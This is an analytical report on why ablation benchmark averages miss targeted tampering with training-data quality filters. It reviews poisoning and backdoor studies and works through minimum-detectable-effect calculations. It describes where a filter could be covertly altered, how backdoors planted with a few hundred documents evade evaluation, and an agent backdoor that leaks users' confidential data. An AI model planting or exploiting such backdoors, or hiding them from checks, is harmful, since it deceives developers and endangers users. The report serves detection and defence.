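# Why benchmark averages miss targeted tampering with training-data filters, and how to detect it

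## How training-data filters work and how developers test them

A data filter is a program or model that selects which documents a developer keeps for training a language model. Developers need filters because they train largely on web text, much of which is poor training material, such as navigation menus, gibberish, and pages copied across hundreds of sites. Commonly used filters give each document a quality score and keep those that score above a threshold. Someone who altered such a filter could change what a model learns about one small subject without changing what it learns about others.

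Developers usually test a filter by training a small model on the data it keeps and averaging that model's scores on standard benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to tell whether the filter produces better models in general. It is much less clear whether the test can also reveal a small, targeted change to the filter; that depends on how the filter and the test work.

### From web pages to training text

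A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots taken since 2007. Many companies treat how they turn this archive into training data as a trade secret, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents the process. The team, at Hugging Face, took 96 snapshots, extracted the readable text from the HTML, dropped blocklisted addresses and pages not in English, discarded near-duplicates, and applied simple rules, such as removing any page on which very few lines end in punctuation. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens.

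*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filtering process that started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules about length, symbols, spam phrases and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. A quality filter then scored every remaining document.

At that scale the filter has to use little compute, which rules out having a large language model read everything. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that a neural-network filter takes about 6,000 hours of GPU time to score 15 trillion tokens. FastText, a much simpler classifier that works from words and short runs of words, takes about 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors.

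### Classifier-based quality filtering

Most of these filters use a method called classifier-based quality filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form. The developer starts with a small set of documents that someone considers good, such as mathematical web pages or answers written for an instruction dataset. A second model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (here, 384) that is similar for similar documents. The developer then takes equal numbers of embeddings from the good set and the web crawl and fits a logistic regression, which finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two groups.

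The regression gives each new document x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely x is to belong to the good set. To set the threshold, the developer scores a sample of the crawl and picks a fraction to keep. For example, to keep the top 10%, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 90% of the crawl falls below.

If the classifier were ideal, the score would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

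where p_good(x) is the probability of the document under the good set and p_web(x) its probability under the crawl. A document therefore scores well by being likely in the one and unlikely in the other. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this second condition does a lot of the work. Models trained on more strictly filtered data generally did better on tests, yet they often became worse at predicting the good set itself. The filter helps mainly by throwing out noise. That matters for anyone examining a filter, because a filter can throw out noise perfectly well and still treat some small subject very strangely. The score is one number for the whole document, with no separate entry for what the document is about.

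### Where open models enter

FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues filtered from FineWeb, replaces the set of good documents with grades from an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The team had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They then fitted a linear regression to predict those grades from embeddings produced by another open model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, whose weights they left unchanged. They used 410,000 of the graded pages for fitting and 50,000 for validation. To filter FineWeb, they rounded the regression's output to a whole number and kept every page that scored 3 or above, which left about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

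This filter reached an F1 score of 82% on the validation pages. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pages that the filter accepted. Llama's grades determined which pages counted as deserving, so if Llama graded some class of page wrongly and the regression copied the mistake, the F1 score would go up.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked people to grade 100 pages by the same criteria, and their grades were 0.77 points lower on average than those of the labelling model, a slightly later version of Llama. They had chosen pages on which the filter was already behaving oddly, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Still, the result shows that much of the problem starts in the labels, before the classifier is trained.

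Other developers reuse these parts. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit has a component that loads the FineWeb-Edu classifier directly from Hugging Face's site. NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* starts from the same embedding model and uses the same sample of pages, but with new labels from a different open model, Mixtral 8x22B. It was one of the classifiers used to produce the Nemotron-CC dataset. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses FineWeb-Edu's labelling instructions for a filter with a different design. Filters from different organisations may therefore share a component, and a fault in that component could affect every filter that uses it.

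A developer can also build the whole filter in-house. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes how a strong language model labelled several hundred thousand documents and a small classifier learned from the labels. Reflection had first tried two public filters, FineWeb-Edu's and the fastText filter from a dataset called DCLM, but both agreed poorly with the language model's labels. On a natural sample of web pages, the usual measure of agreement, which runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.66 for FineWeb-Edu, 0.60 for DCLM and 0.95 for Reflection's classifier. Reflection's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's must therefore disagree on many documents, although nobody has tampered with either. The share of documents on which two untampered filters disagree is their honest disagreement.

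### The standard test

Developers test a filter with an ablation run, in which they train small models on different versions of the data and compare them. Penedo and colleagues set out a protocol that became common. Their models had 1.71 billion parameters and, for filtering decisions, trained on about 28 billion tokens drawn at random from the version under test. Only the data changed between versions. For each version they trained two models, each with its own random sample and random starting weights, to reduce the effect of chance.

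The team then tested both models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage). To save time, the team used only 1,000 questions from each large benchmark. The benchmark average is the mean score over all eight, and the team judged the version with the higher average to be better.

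Three of their new rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which discards more than nine-tenths of its input, raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57% in a longer run of 350 billion tokens. These effects came from very large changes to the data. A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of its size will usually find. With two runs and 1,000-question benchmarks, that difference is unlikely to be tiny.

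Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset. This was sensible because they wanted a score that described the dataset as a whole. But a test whose result shifted because one sample happened to include a few more pages on a rare subject would have looked noisy and been a poor candidate for selection.

### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

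The FineWeb protocol dates from 2024, and its basic form is still in use, though developers have changed much else. *TBDFiltering*, for example, compares models trained on 172 billion tokens across eight tasks. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens for each filter and uses average rank across benchmarks as its final measure.

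Some of the changes save compute. *Ultra-FineWeb* takes a 1-billion-parameter model that has nearly finished training and trains it on a final 10 billion tokens, 30% of which are candidate data. This takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a comparable model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* describes a similar short test that uses half candidate data and half ordinary web text.

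In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small training runs to choose data, and show that a minor change in training settings can change the choice. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each of two versions of the DCLM dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, reversed the ranking of the two versions. They recommend comparing datasets at a very low learning rate, where the rankings held steady as models grew.

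*Olmo 3* tries to reduce noise in benchmark scores. It groups its 43 tasks by ability and averages the scores within each group. It uses full question sets where they exist because the 1,000-question versions proved too noisy. For the smallest models, it replaces right-or-wrong marking with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer.

Reflection's method differs most from averaging benchmark scores. The Beam report evaluates changes to the data by measuring validation loss, the model's error in predicting text held back from training, on a series of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It converts the loss into compute efficiency, which is the amount of computation the old recipe would need to reach that loss, divided by the amount the new recipe used. Reflection treats a difference in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise.

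These refinements measure general quality better, but they still average loss over large validation sets, and none was aimed at tampering. The Beam report's more promising checks use less compute and examine the filter's decisions directly, without a trained model. One tests the filter on a few hand-picked documents, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, chosen to expose particular failures. Reflection built this check to measure quality, and it would expose a targeted change only if someone had thought to include documents on the targeted subject.

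### Two kinds of tampering

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could affect its behaviour, including changes to training data and infrastructure. A data filter is part of that infrastructure. This report focuses on changes aimed at a narrow class, meaning a small set of documents that share a subject, a source or a wording.

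Removal tampering alters a filter so that it drops a narrow class of documents it would otherwise keep. The model then learns less about the subject, or learns only the side that the remaining documents present. Developers sometimes themselves decide to remove a dangerous subject, which looks the same from outside.

Admission tampering alters a filter so that it keeps a narrow class of data it would otherwise drop. The obvious reason to do this is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Applying this figure to models many times larger is an extrapolation, but the number of documents needed hardly grew over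 the range the researchers tested.

A change could enter a filter through its labels, its weights or its threshold. A classifier that learns from altered labels will reproduce the alterations, and validation against those same labels won't reveal them. The altered weights could belong to the classifier or to the embedding model beneath it, which many developers download from elsewhere. Changing a single threshold would affect every topic, but *Olmo 3* sorts its documents into 24 topics and sets a separate schedule for each, under which the best-scoring documents may appear up to seven times in training and the worst not at all. A change to one of these schedules could alter how much of a subject appears in training without changing any document's score.

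The last place is the surrounding code, which includes text extraction, language detection, deduplication and the simple rules. The Beam report shows that this code can remove much of the text a developer wants, even when nobody intends harm. Reflection applied a widely used set of rules, at their usual settings, to the technical web pages it had chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of mathematics, code and science.

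An odd decision by a filter is weak evidence of tampering, because untampered filters also favour some topics and admit pages they should reject. FineWeb-Edu keeps relatively more pages on history and teaching, and fewer on business, law and travel. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. At a threshold of 3, three open filters admitted roughly 5–7% of the rewritten pages after scoring the originals at 2 or lower.

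Investigators can use several methods to find tampering that an average could hide. They can give the filter a probe document to see whether it treats a suspected target normally. They can compare the filter's decisions with those of a reference filter, which is one they trust. They can also examine a slice, a group of documents that share a subject, source, language or phrase, instead of all documents together.

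### A running example

This example is invented, but its proportions are close to real ones. A filter scores 10 billion documents, about as many as *Olmo 3* had after deduplication. It keeps the 1 billion with the highest scores, which contain about 1 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per document. Someone may have altered the filter in one of two ways.

| | Honest filter keeps | Altered filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
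| All 10 billion documents | about 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| Removal case: 20,000 documents on one subject | 15,000 | 0 |
| Admission case: 250 planted documents | 0 | 250 |

In the removal case, the unaltered filter keeps three in four documents on the targeted subject, compared with one in ten overall. The altered filter removes all 15,000 documents on that subject that the unaltered filter would keep. They make up 0.0015% of the training set, or some 15 million tokens if they are of average length. In the admission case, the 250 planted documents amount to about 250,000 tokens, or one in every four million documents that the filter keeps. Across all 10 billion documents, the altered filter makes the same decision as the unaltered one 99.99985% of the time in the removal case and 99.9999975% of the time in the admission case.

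## Experiments in which narrow changes to data left benchmark averages intact

An experiment would be the surest way to learn whether a benchmark average would expose the tampering in the running example, but nobody appears to have published one. One team would secretly alter a filter. A second team would then run the usual ablation on the output of the altered and unaltered filters and say whether anything looked wrong.

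Researchers have, however, openly changed training data in several ways and measured both the narrow effect they wanted and the model's general performance. These experiments are only analogues of a tampered filter, and some are much closer than others. Most show that a narrow change can have a large effect on its target while general scores stay the same or rise.

### Removing one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology relevant to weapons out of training data. They wanted to release models that knew little about the subject, so that people could not easily misuse them. Their filter was a safety measure, but it changed the data in the same way as tampering that removes a subject.

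*Deep Ignorance* trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the DCLM web dataset and the last 50 billion from a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction data. One model trained on all the data. Another trained on data that had passed the "strong filter", which dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the second. The filtered model repeated a little of its data so that both models saw the same number of tokens.

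They also trained a model with a weak filter. This filter used the same list in the first stage, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it rated harmless.

| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Biology test, each answer scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
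| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |
| Average of the four general benchmarks | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

The strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of random guessing on the version of the biology test where it had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on either version. The general average fell by only 0.52 points. MMLU fell by 1.71 points, which a developer checking each benchmark might have questioned, but small rises on LAMBADA and HellaSwag offset part of that drop in the average.

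The weak filter is more worrying because the model trained on the data it filtered lost nine points on the multiple-choice biology test, yet had a general average 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered model's. A developer who chose filters by general average, as is usual, would have seen this one as an improvement and chosen it.

Most of that gain may not be real. Nearly all of it came from LAMBADA, and O'Brien and colleagues report a LAMBADA score of 51.87% in a second table for what appears to be the same unfiltered model. The gain shrinks to half a point when calculated from that table. The unfiltered model's average differs by 1.3 points between the two tables, so a developer would have had little reason to treat the strong filter's 0.52-point drop as meaningful.

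This experiment removed 8.42% of documents, compared with 0.0015% in the running example's removal case. Much of the removed text had little to do with the target. When the team tested the term list on labelled documents, only 44% of those it flagged concerned the subject, and the share is probably lower on ordinary web pages. The general average barely moved under a change thousands of times larger than the removal case, so a smaller change should move it even less.

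The effect of the smaller change on a model's knowledge is harder to estimate. A model that never sees the 15,000 targeted documents ought to know much less about their subject, but it could still learn something from passing mentions elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose filter removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents. They left it out of their main tests, but it would be an easy starting point for studying smaller removals.

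### Why the biology test needed cleaning

The biology test is part of WMDP, a public set of expert-written questions about knowledge that could contribute to weapons. It has 1,273 biology questions with four options each, and many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%.

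A model can therefore do well on this test without knowing the biology. The team removed 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and used the remaining 868 for the multiple-choice scores above. For the other version of the test, they dropped 197 questions that only make sense with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

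In a separate table, whose figures differ from those above by less than a point, the strong-filter model scored 49% on the guessable questions and 35% on the rest, which make up the cleaned test. The full test would therefore have overstated the model's knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions, so the gap between the two models was wider there (24 points) than on the cleaned test (under 9). Perhaps recognising a plausible answer takes some familiarity with biology too. Cleaning was essential for judging how much biology knowledge the filtered model retained, but it mattered less for detecting a difference between the two models.

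The team also checked whether the filtered model scored lower merely because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the biology test and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

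The filtered models relearned little of the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of closely related text. However, they could answer questions about it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a developer who tested such a model with a search tool might not notice the missing knowledge.

These results depended on knowing which subject to test. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the subject themselves, and experts had already written a test for it. The WMDP paper reports that its tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone examining a suspect filter doesn't know at first which subject to test, and usually has no test ready for it.

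### Averages that rise while something else gets worse

Ordinary quality filtering can produce the same pattern without tampering. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues on models with 350 million parameters, stricter filters generally raised test scores but often made models worse at predicting the good set. The main test was ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. The exception was a filter that used mathematical web pages as its good set, where accuracy dipped at the strictest setting.

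They then took KnowledgePile, one of the good sets they had used to build a filter, and divided its documents into ten equal groups by the filter's own quality score. They measured each model's loss (its error in predicting text) on each group. As the filter became stricter, loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily, while loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply.

Nait Saada and colleagues regard this as helpful on the whole. The lowest-scoring documents most resemble the raw crawl, so they are probably the noisiest part of the good set. That seems reasonable for the group overall, but an individual document can resemble the crawl and still have value. The rise in ARC-Easy accuracy doesn't show which documents the models had stopped predicting well.

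This experiment is the most like an ablation run of those here, because it combines a real quality filter with small models and a standard benchmark. It is less like tampering, because the affected documents made up a tenth of a collection of a million and shared a range of scores rather than a subject.

A score can also rise while a planted behaviour stays in place. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by browsing the web or using software tools. They added a small number of corrupted examples to an agent's fine-tuning data so that it would leak a user's confidential information whenever a trigger appeared. The agents did so more than 80% of the time and still completed about as many tasks successfully. Further training that rewarded an agent for completing tasks raised its success rate but did not remove the backdoor.

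This evidence about admission comes from fine-tuning, where each example has much more influence than a web page does in pretraining. The two benchmarks were also small, with 115 and 165 tasks, so they could not have revealed a slight loss of ability.

The same study included an experiment more relevant to data filters. Boisvert and colleagues took a base model that already contained a backdoor, as if a developer had unknowingly downloaded it, and fine-tuned it on clean data. The attack still worked. Developers often build filters from downloaded models too. FineWeb-Edu's creators left the weights of their embedding model unchanged, so their training would have done even less to remove a hidden behaviour. The study tested agents, though, and did not test whether a backdoor in an embedding model would lead to wrong quality scores.

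### Adding false medical text

Admission tampering does not need a trigger like the one used in the experiments on agents. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of the Pile, an open training dataset, with articles containing medical misinformation. Human reviewers judged the models' passages on medical topics and found that harmful ones were more common even when only 0.001% of the training tokens had been replaced. The corrupted models still matched clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

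According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most of the models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The larger models had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest dose of poisoned data to have a significant effect was 0.001% of the larger models' training tokens. This is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles at the average length of 600 tokens.

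The effect at this dose was modest. In a summary for the medical site JournalFeed, Babatunde Carew puts the increase in inaccurate responses at about 5%, with a P value of 0.038. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 26 attempts if the misinformation had no effect. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The result would be more convincing if someone repeated it.

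The benchmark result is important because several of the tests covered medicine, the field of the altered data. Besides LAMBADA and HellaSwag, Alber and colleagues used MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams), PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts), MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams) and two medical sections of MMLU. The medical tests contained 6,493 questions. They also repeated the multiple-choice tests with the options in different orders, since models' answers tend to be biased towards certain positions.

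Those questions may have failed to reveal the misinformation for at least two reasons. First, they cover the whole of medicine. MedMCQA alone has more than 2,000 topics, so only a few questions can have concerned the claims in the planted articles. Second, models this small, with so little training, probably do not score far above guessing on professional medical exams, so misinformation could not lower their scores much. If the second reason is the main one, the same dose might cause a visible drop in a stronger model, and the result is weaker evidence about medical benchmarks in general than it seems.

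Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the corrupted models. They told one model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another model, which had been trained on more corrupted data, on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of this significantly reduced the harmful output, although they caution in the supplement that models trained to follow instructions might have responded better. However, they caught 91.9% of the harmful passages by comparing the medical claims in a model's output with a database of known medical relationships.

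### Planting a backdoor with a few hundred documents

The admission case in the running example uses 250 planted documents, a figure from Souly, Rando and colleagues' 2025 study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable,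 and treated an increase of 50 as a clear sign of a working backdoor.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few to implant the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. The running example's trillion-token dataset is about four times the size of the largest one in the study.

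Standard benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so there is little reason to expect a backdoor to change benchmark scores. Souly and colleagues tested this on models they had backdoored during fine-tuning, which scored about as well as models fine-tuned without the planted examples. For the models they backdoored in pretraining, the evidence is that the models wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

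In a further experiment, the team trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after the trigger. A very similar phrase did not cause the switch, so an investigator who guessed the trigger almost correctly would have seen a normal model.

An earlier study looked at whether planted behaviours survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. They tested four behaviours separately:

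- producing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating the private contents of a prompt after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- preferring a particular product or stating a particular falsehood, with no trigger.

After chatbot training, all of these behaviours persisted except compliance with harmful requests. The team then tried smaller doses of the gibberish behaviour, which clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data. Without the trigger, the models with this backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

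The false beliefs are especially relevant to admission tampering because they affected anyone who asked about the subject. One example was the claim that California is larger than Texas, which a benchmark would expose only if it included that comparison.

The two studies agree fairly well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the data was about a million tokens, and the gibberish behaviour did not clearly survive at a tenth of that, about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues succeeded with about 420,000 tokens and failed with about 170,000. The documents differed, so the match is loose, but both studies suggest that planting a simple behaviour in models of this size takes at least a few hundred thousand tokens.

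### How far these results apply to a tampered filter

The changes in these experiments made up a larger share of the data than those in the running example.

| Experiment | Share of training data changed | Running example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 8.42% of documents | 0.0015% (removal) | about 5,600 |
| Alber and colleagues, smallest effective dose | 0.001% of tokens | 0.000025% (admission) | 40 |
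| Zhang and colleagues, smallest dose that clearly persisted | 0.001% of tokens | 0.000025% (admission) | 40 |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, largest model | 0.00016% of tokens | 0.000025% (admission) | about 6 |

Smaller changes to the training data should be harder to see in a benchmark average, but they are also less likely to achieve anything, unless the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues have good evidence that it does for simple backdoors, but nobody has shown the same for medical misinformation or for removing a subject from the training data.

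The planted behaviours were also simple. Researchers chose gibberish and language switching because they are easy to measure, but an attacker would probably want something more useful. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Zhang and colleagues failed to plant lasting compliance with harmful requests, even with 0.1% of the data poisoned, which suggests that some complex behaviours do, although they think their models may have been too weak to learn it.

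Later training may also remove some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching behaviour gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic chatbot training. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors can persist, which is evidence that some would survive, but their models had been trained on only about 5% of the data that a full training run would use.

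Another objection to worrying about admission tampering is that an attacker may not need it. Zhang and colleagues argue that much planted text would pass the usual filters anyway, because it is ordinary English without the formatting debris that filters detect. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text shortly before a snapshot, or about 0.27% of the training data for the open model OLMo. That is more than 10,000 times the share in the admission case, and the attacker would need no access to the filter.

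This objection has some force. It also means that finding planted documents in a training set does not show that anyone altered the filter. But Zhang and colleagues were mainly discussing deduplication and simple rules. A quality filter that keeps one document in ten is harder to pass, and Zhang and colleagues accept that existing filters might catch the gibberish documents and some of the harmful ones. Admission tampering would still be useful to an attacker whose documents an unaltered filter would reject. Attackers who can write in a style that passes the filter need it less, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting suggests.

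The main difference between these experiments and a tampered filter is that almost all the researchers changed the data directly. They chose exactly which documents to add, or removed documents using an openly documented list of terms. Someone who altered a classifier's weights might be less precise. The altered filter could give wrong scores to documents that only resemble the target, and enough of these errors might change general benchmark scores. The experiments are therefore most informative about tampering that affects little besides its target. The missing experiment would have to measure how precise a covert change to a real filter would be, and whether its side effects would show up in an ablation run.

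## Calculating what an ablation run can detect

We can predict much of the missing experiment's result without running it, by comparing the effect that a narrow change should have on a benchmark average with the smallest effect we could distinguish from chance in an ablation run. In the running example's removal case, the expected effect is about 50 times too small to detect.

### How an average dilutes a narrow effect

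A benchmark average is a weighted sum of scores on individual questions. If question i has weight w_i, and altering the filter changes a model's chance of answering it correctly by d_i, the expected change in the average is

ΔA = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_N d_N.

Suppose that all N questions have equal weight and that k of them rest on the targeted subject. The model's accuracy on those k questions falls by d, and its accuracy on the rest stays the same. The sum then reduces to

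ΔA = (k / N) × d.

The FineWeb protocol uses about 8,000 questions, because it has eight benchmarks and cuts the large ones to 1,000. Suppose 10 of them depend on the removed subject and have four options each, and a model trained on the unaltered filter's output gets half of those right. A model trained on the altered filter's output has to guess, so it gets a quarter right. The average score falls by (10 / 8,000) × 0.25 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points.

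Ten questions is a generous assumption. The targeted documents make up 0.0015% of the training set, and a benchmark that covered subjects in the same proportion would contain 0.12 questions about them, which usually means none. The average counts each benchmark equally, so a question in a 500-question benchmark counts twice as much as one in a 1,000-question benchmark, but this makes little difference. If all ten questions were in the 500-question benchmark, the average would drop by 0.06 points.

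### The minimum detectable effect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to judge whether a difference between two models' scores is more than chance. The method treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its writers could have asked. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary from one such sample to another.

Both models answer the same questions, so the calculation can use the difference between their scores on each one. This is called a paired comparison. Its standard error is

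SE = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n), where Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

If answers are marked right or wrong and two models each have 50% accuracy, the variance of each model's score per question is 0.25. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both tend to miss the same questions, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. With 8,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.56 percentage points.

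A tester who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms treats a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25 / 8,000) = 0.0157,

or about 1.6 points, compared with an effect of 0.03. An ablation would raise the alarm 5.04% of the time if someone had removed the subject and 5.00% of the time if nobody had.

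The correlation of 0.5 is a fair assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy that is 0.25, the figure used here. Two ablation models trained on nearly identical data might agree more than most pairs, but even at a correlation of 0.9 the minimum detectable effect would be 0.7 points, 22 times the effect of the tampering.

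Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed to detect a given difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(s_A − s_B) / δ².

For the unrounded difference of 0.03125 points, this comes to about 20 million questions, assuming that one in 800 still concerns the removed subject. A test only on that subject would need far fewer, because the difference there is 25 points. The variances are 0.25 for the model that gets half right and 0.1875 for the one that guesses. The covariance is roughly zero, since the guesses are no more likely to be right on the questions the other model gets right. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 55 questions for each model to answer.

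In Miller's worked example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12. With that value, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 727 questions, not 969. This doesn't affect the formula, and it only makes the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions more cautious than it needs to be.

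### Noise between training runs

A developer who only wants to know whether a change in the data altered the scores on these 8,000 questions can reasonably ignore the noise from sampling the questions. Scores will still vary between models that differ only in their starting weights or in which documents they happened to be trained on.

Several teams have measured this variation. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on each of seven web datasets, giving each model its own random sample of 350 billion tokens. The standard deviation of the average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.75 points, depending on the dataset and the set of benchmarks. This variation was small enough for the comparison they cared about, in which their new dataset beat FineWeb by 2.14 points on their main set of benchmarks.

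It is not nearly precise enough for the removal case. Even with the smallest of those standard deviations, detecting a drop of 0.03 points would take 2 × (2.80 × 0.10 / 0.03125)², or about 160, training runs for each version of the data. The true number could be quite different because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, but no developer trains close to 160 models per version.

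Scores on a single benchmark vary more. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the last 30 checkpoints saved while training 1-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. Stopping training slightly earlier or later could have changed the score by more than 50 times the removal effect.

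In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often small runs lead to the right choice of data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Although the datasets came from different sources or had been through quite different filters, ranking them with 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two, as judged by the 1-billion-parameter models, only about 80% of the time. On most tasks, the standard deviation between repeated runs at the largest size reached 2 points for some datasets.

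Better measurement would lower the minimum detectable effect, but not by enough. Heineman and colleagues recommend replacing accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. Across their 30 benchmarks, this roughly tripled the ratio of signal (the spread of scores between models) to noise (the variation between late checkpoints). Wang estimates that averaging 36 predictions for each question could reduce the detectable difference on one coding benchmark to about a quarter of its original size. If the same reduction held for an ablation, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.4 points, still 12 times too large.

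Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full benchmark and led to slightly more reliable decisions about data. A developer who followed the recommendation to use only those subjects would stop testing the others, which could make tampering harder to detect.

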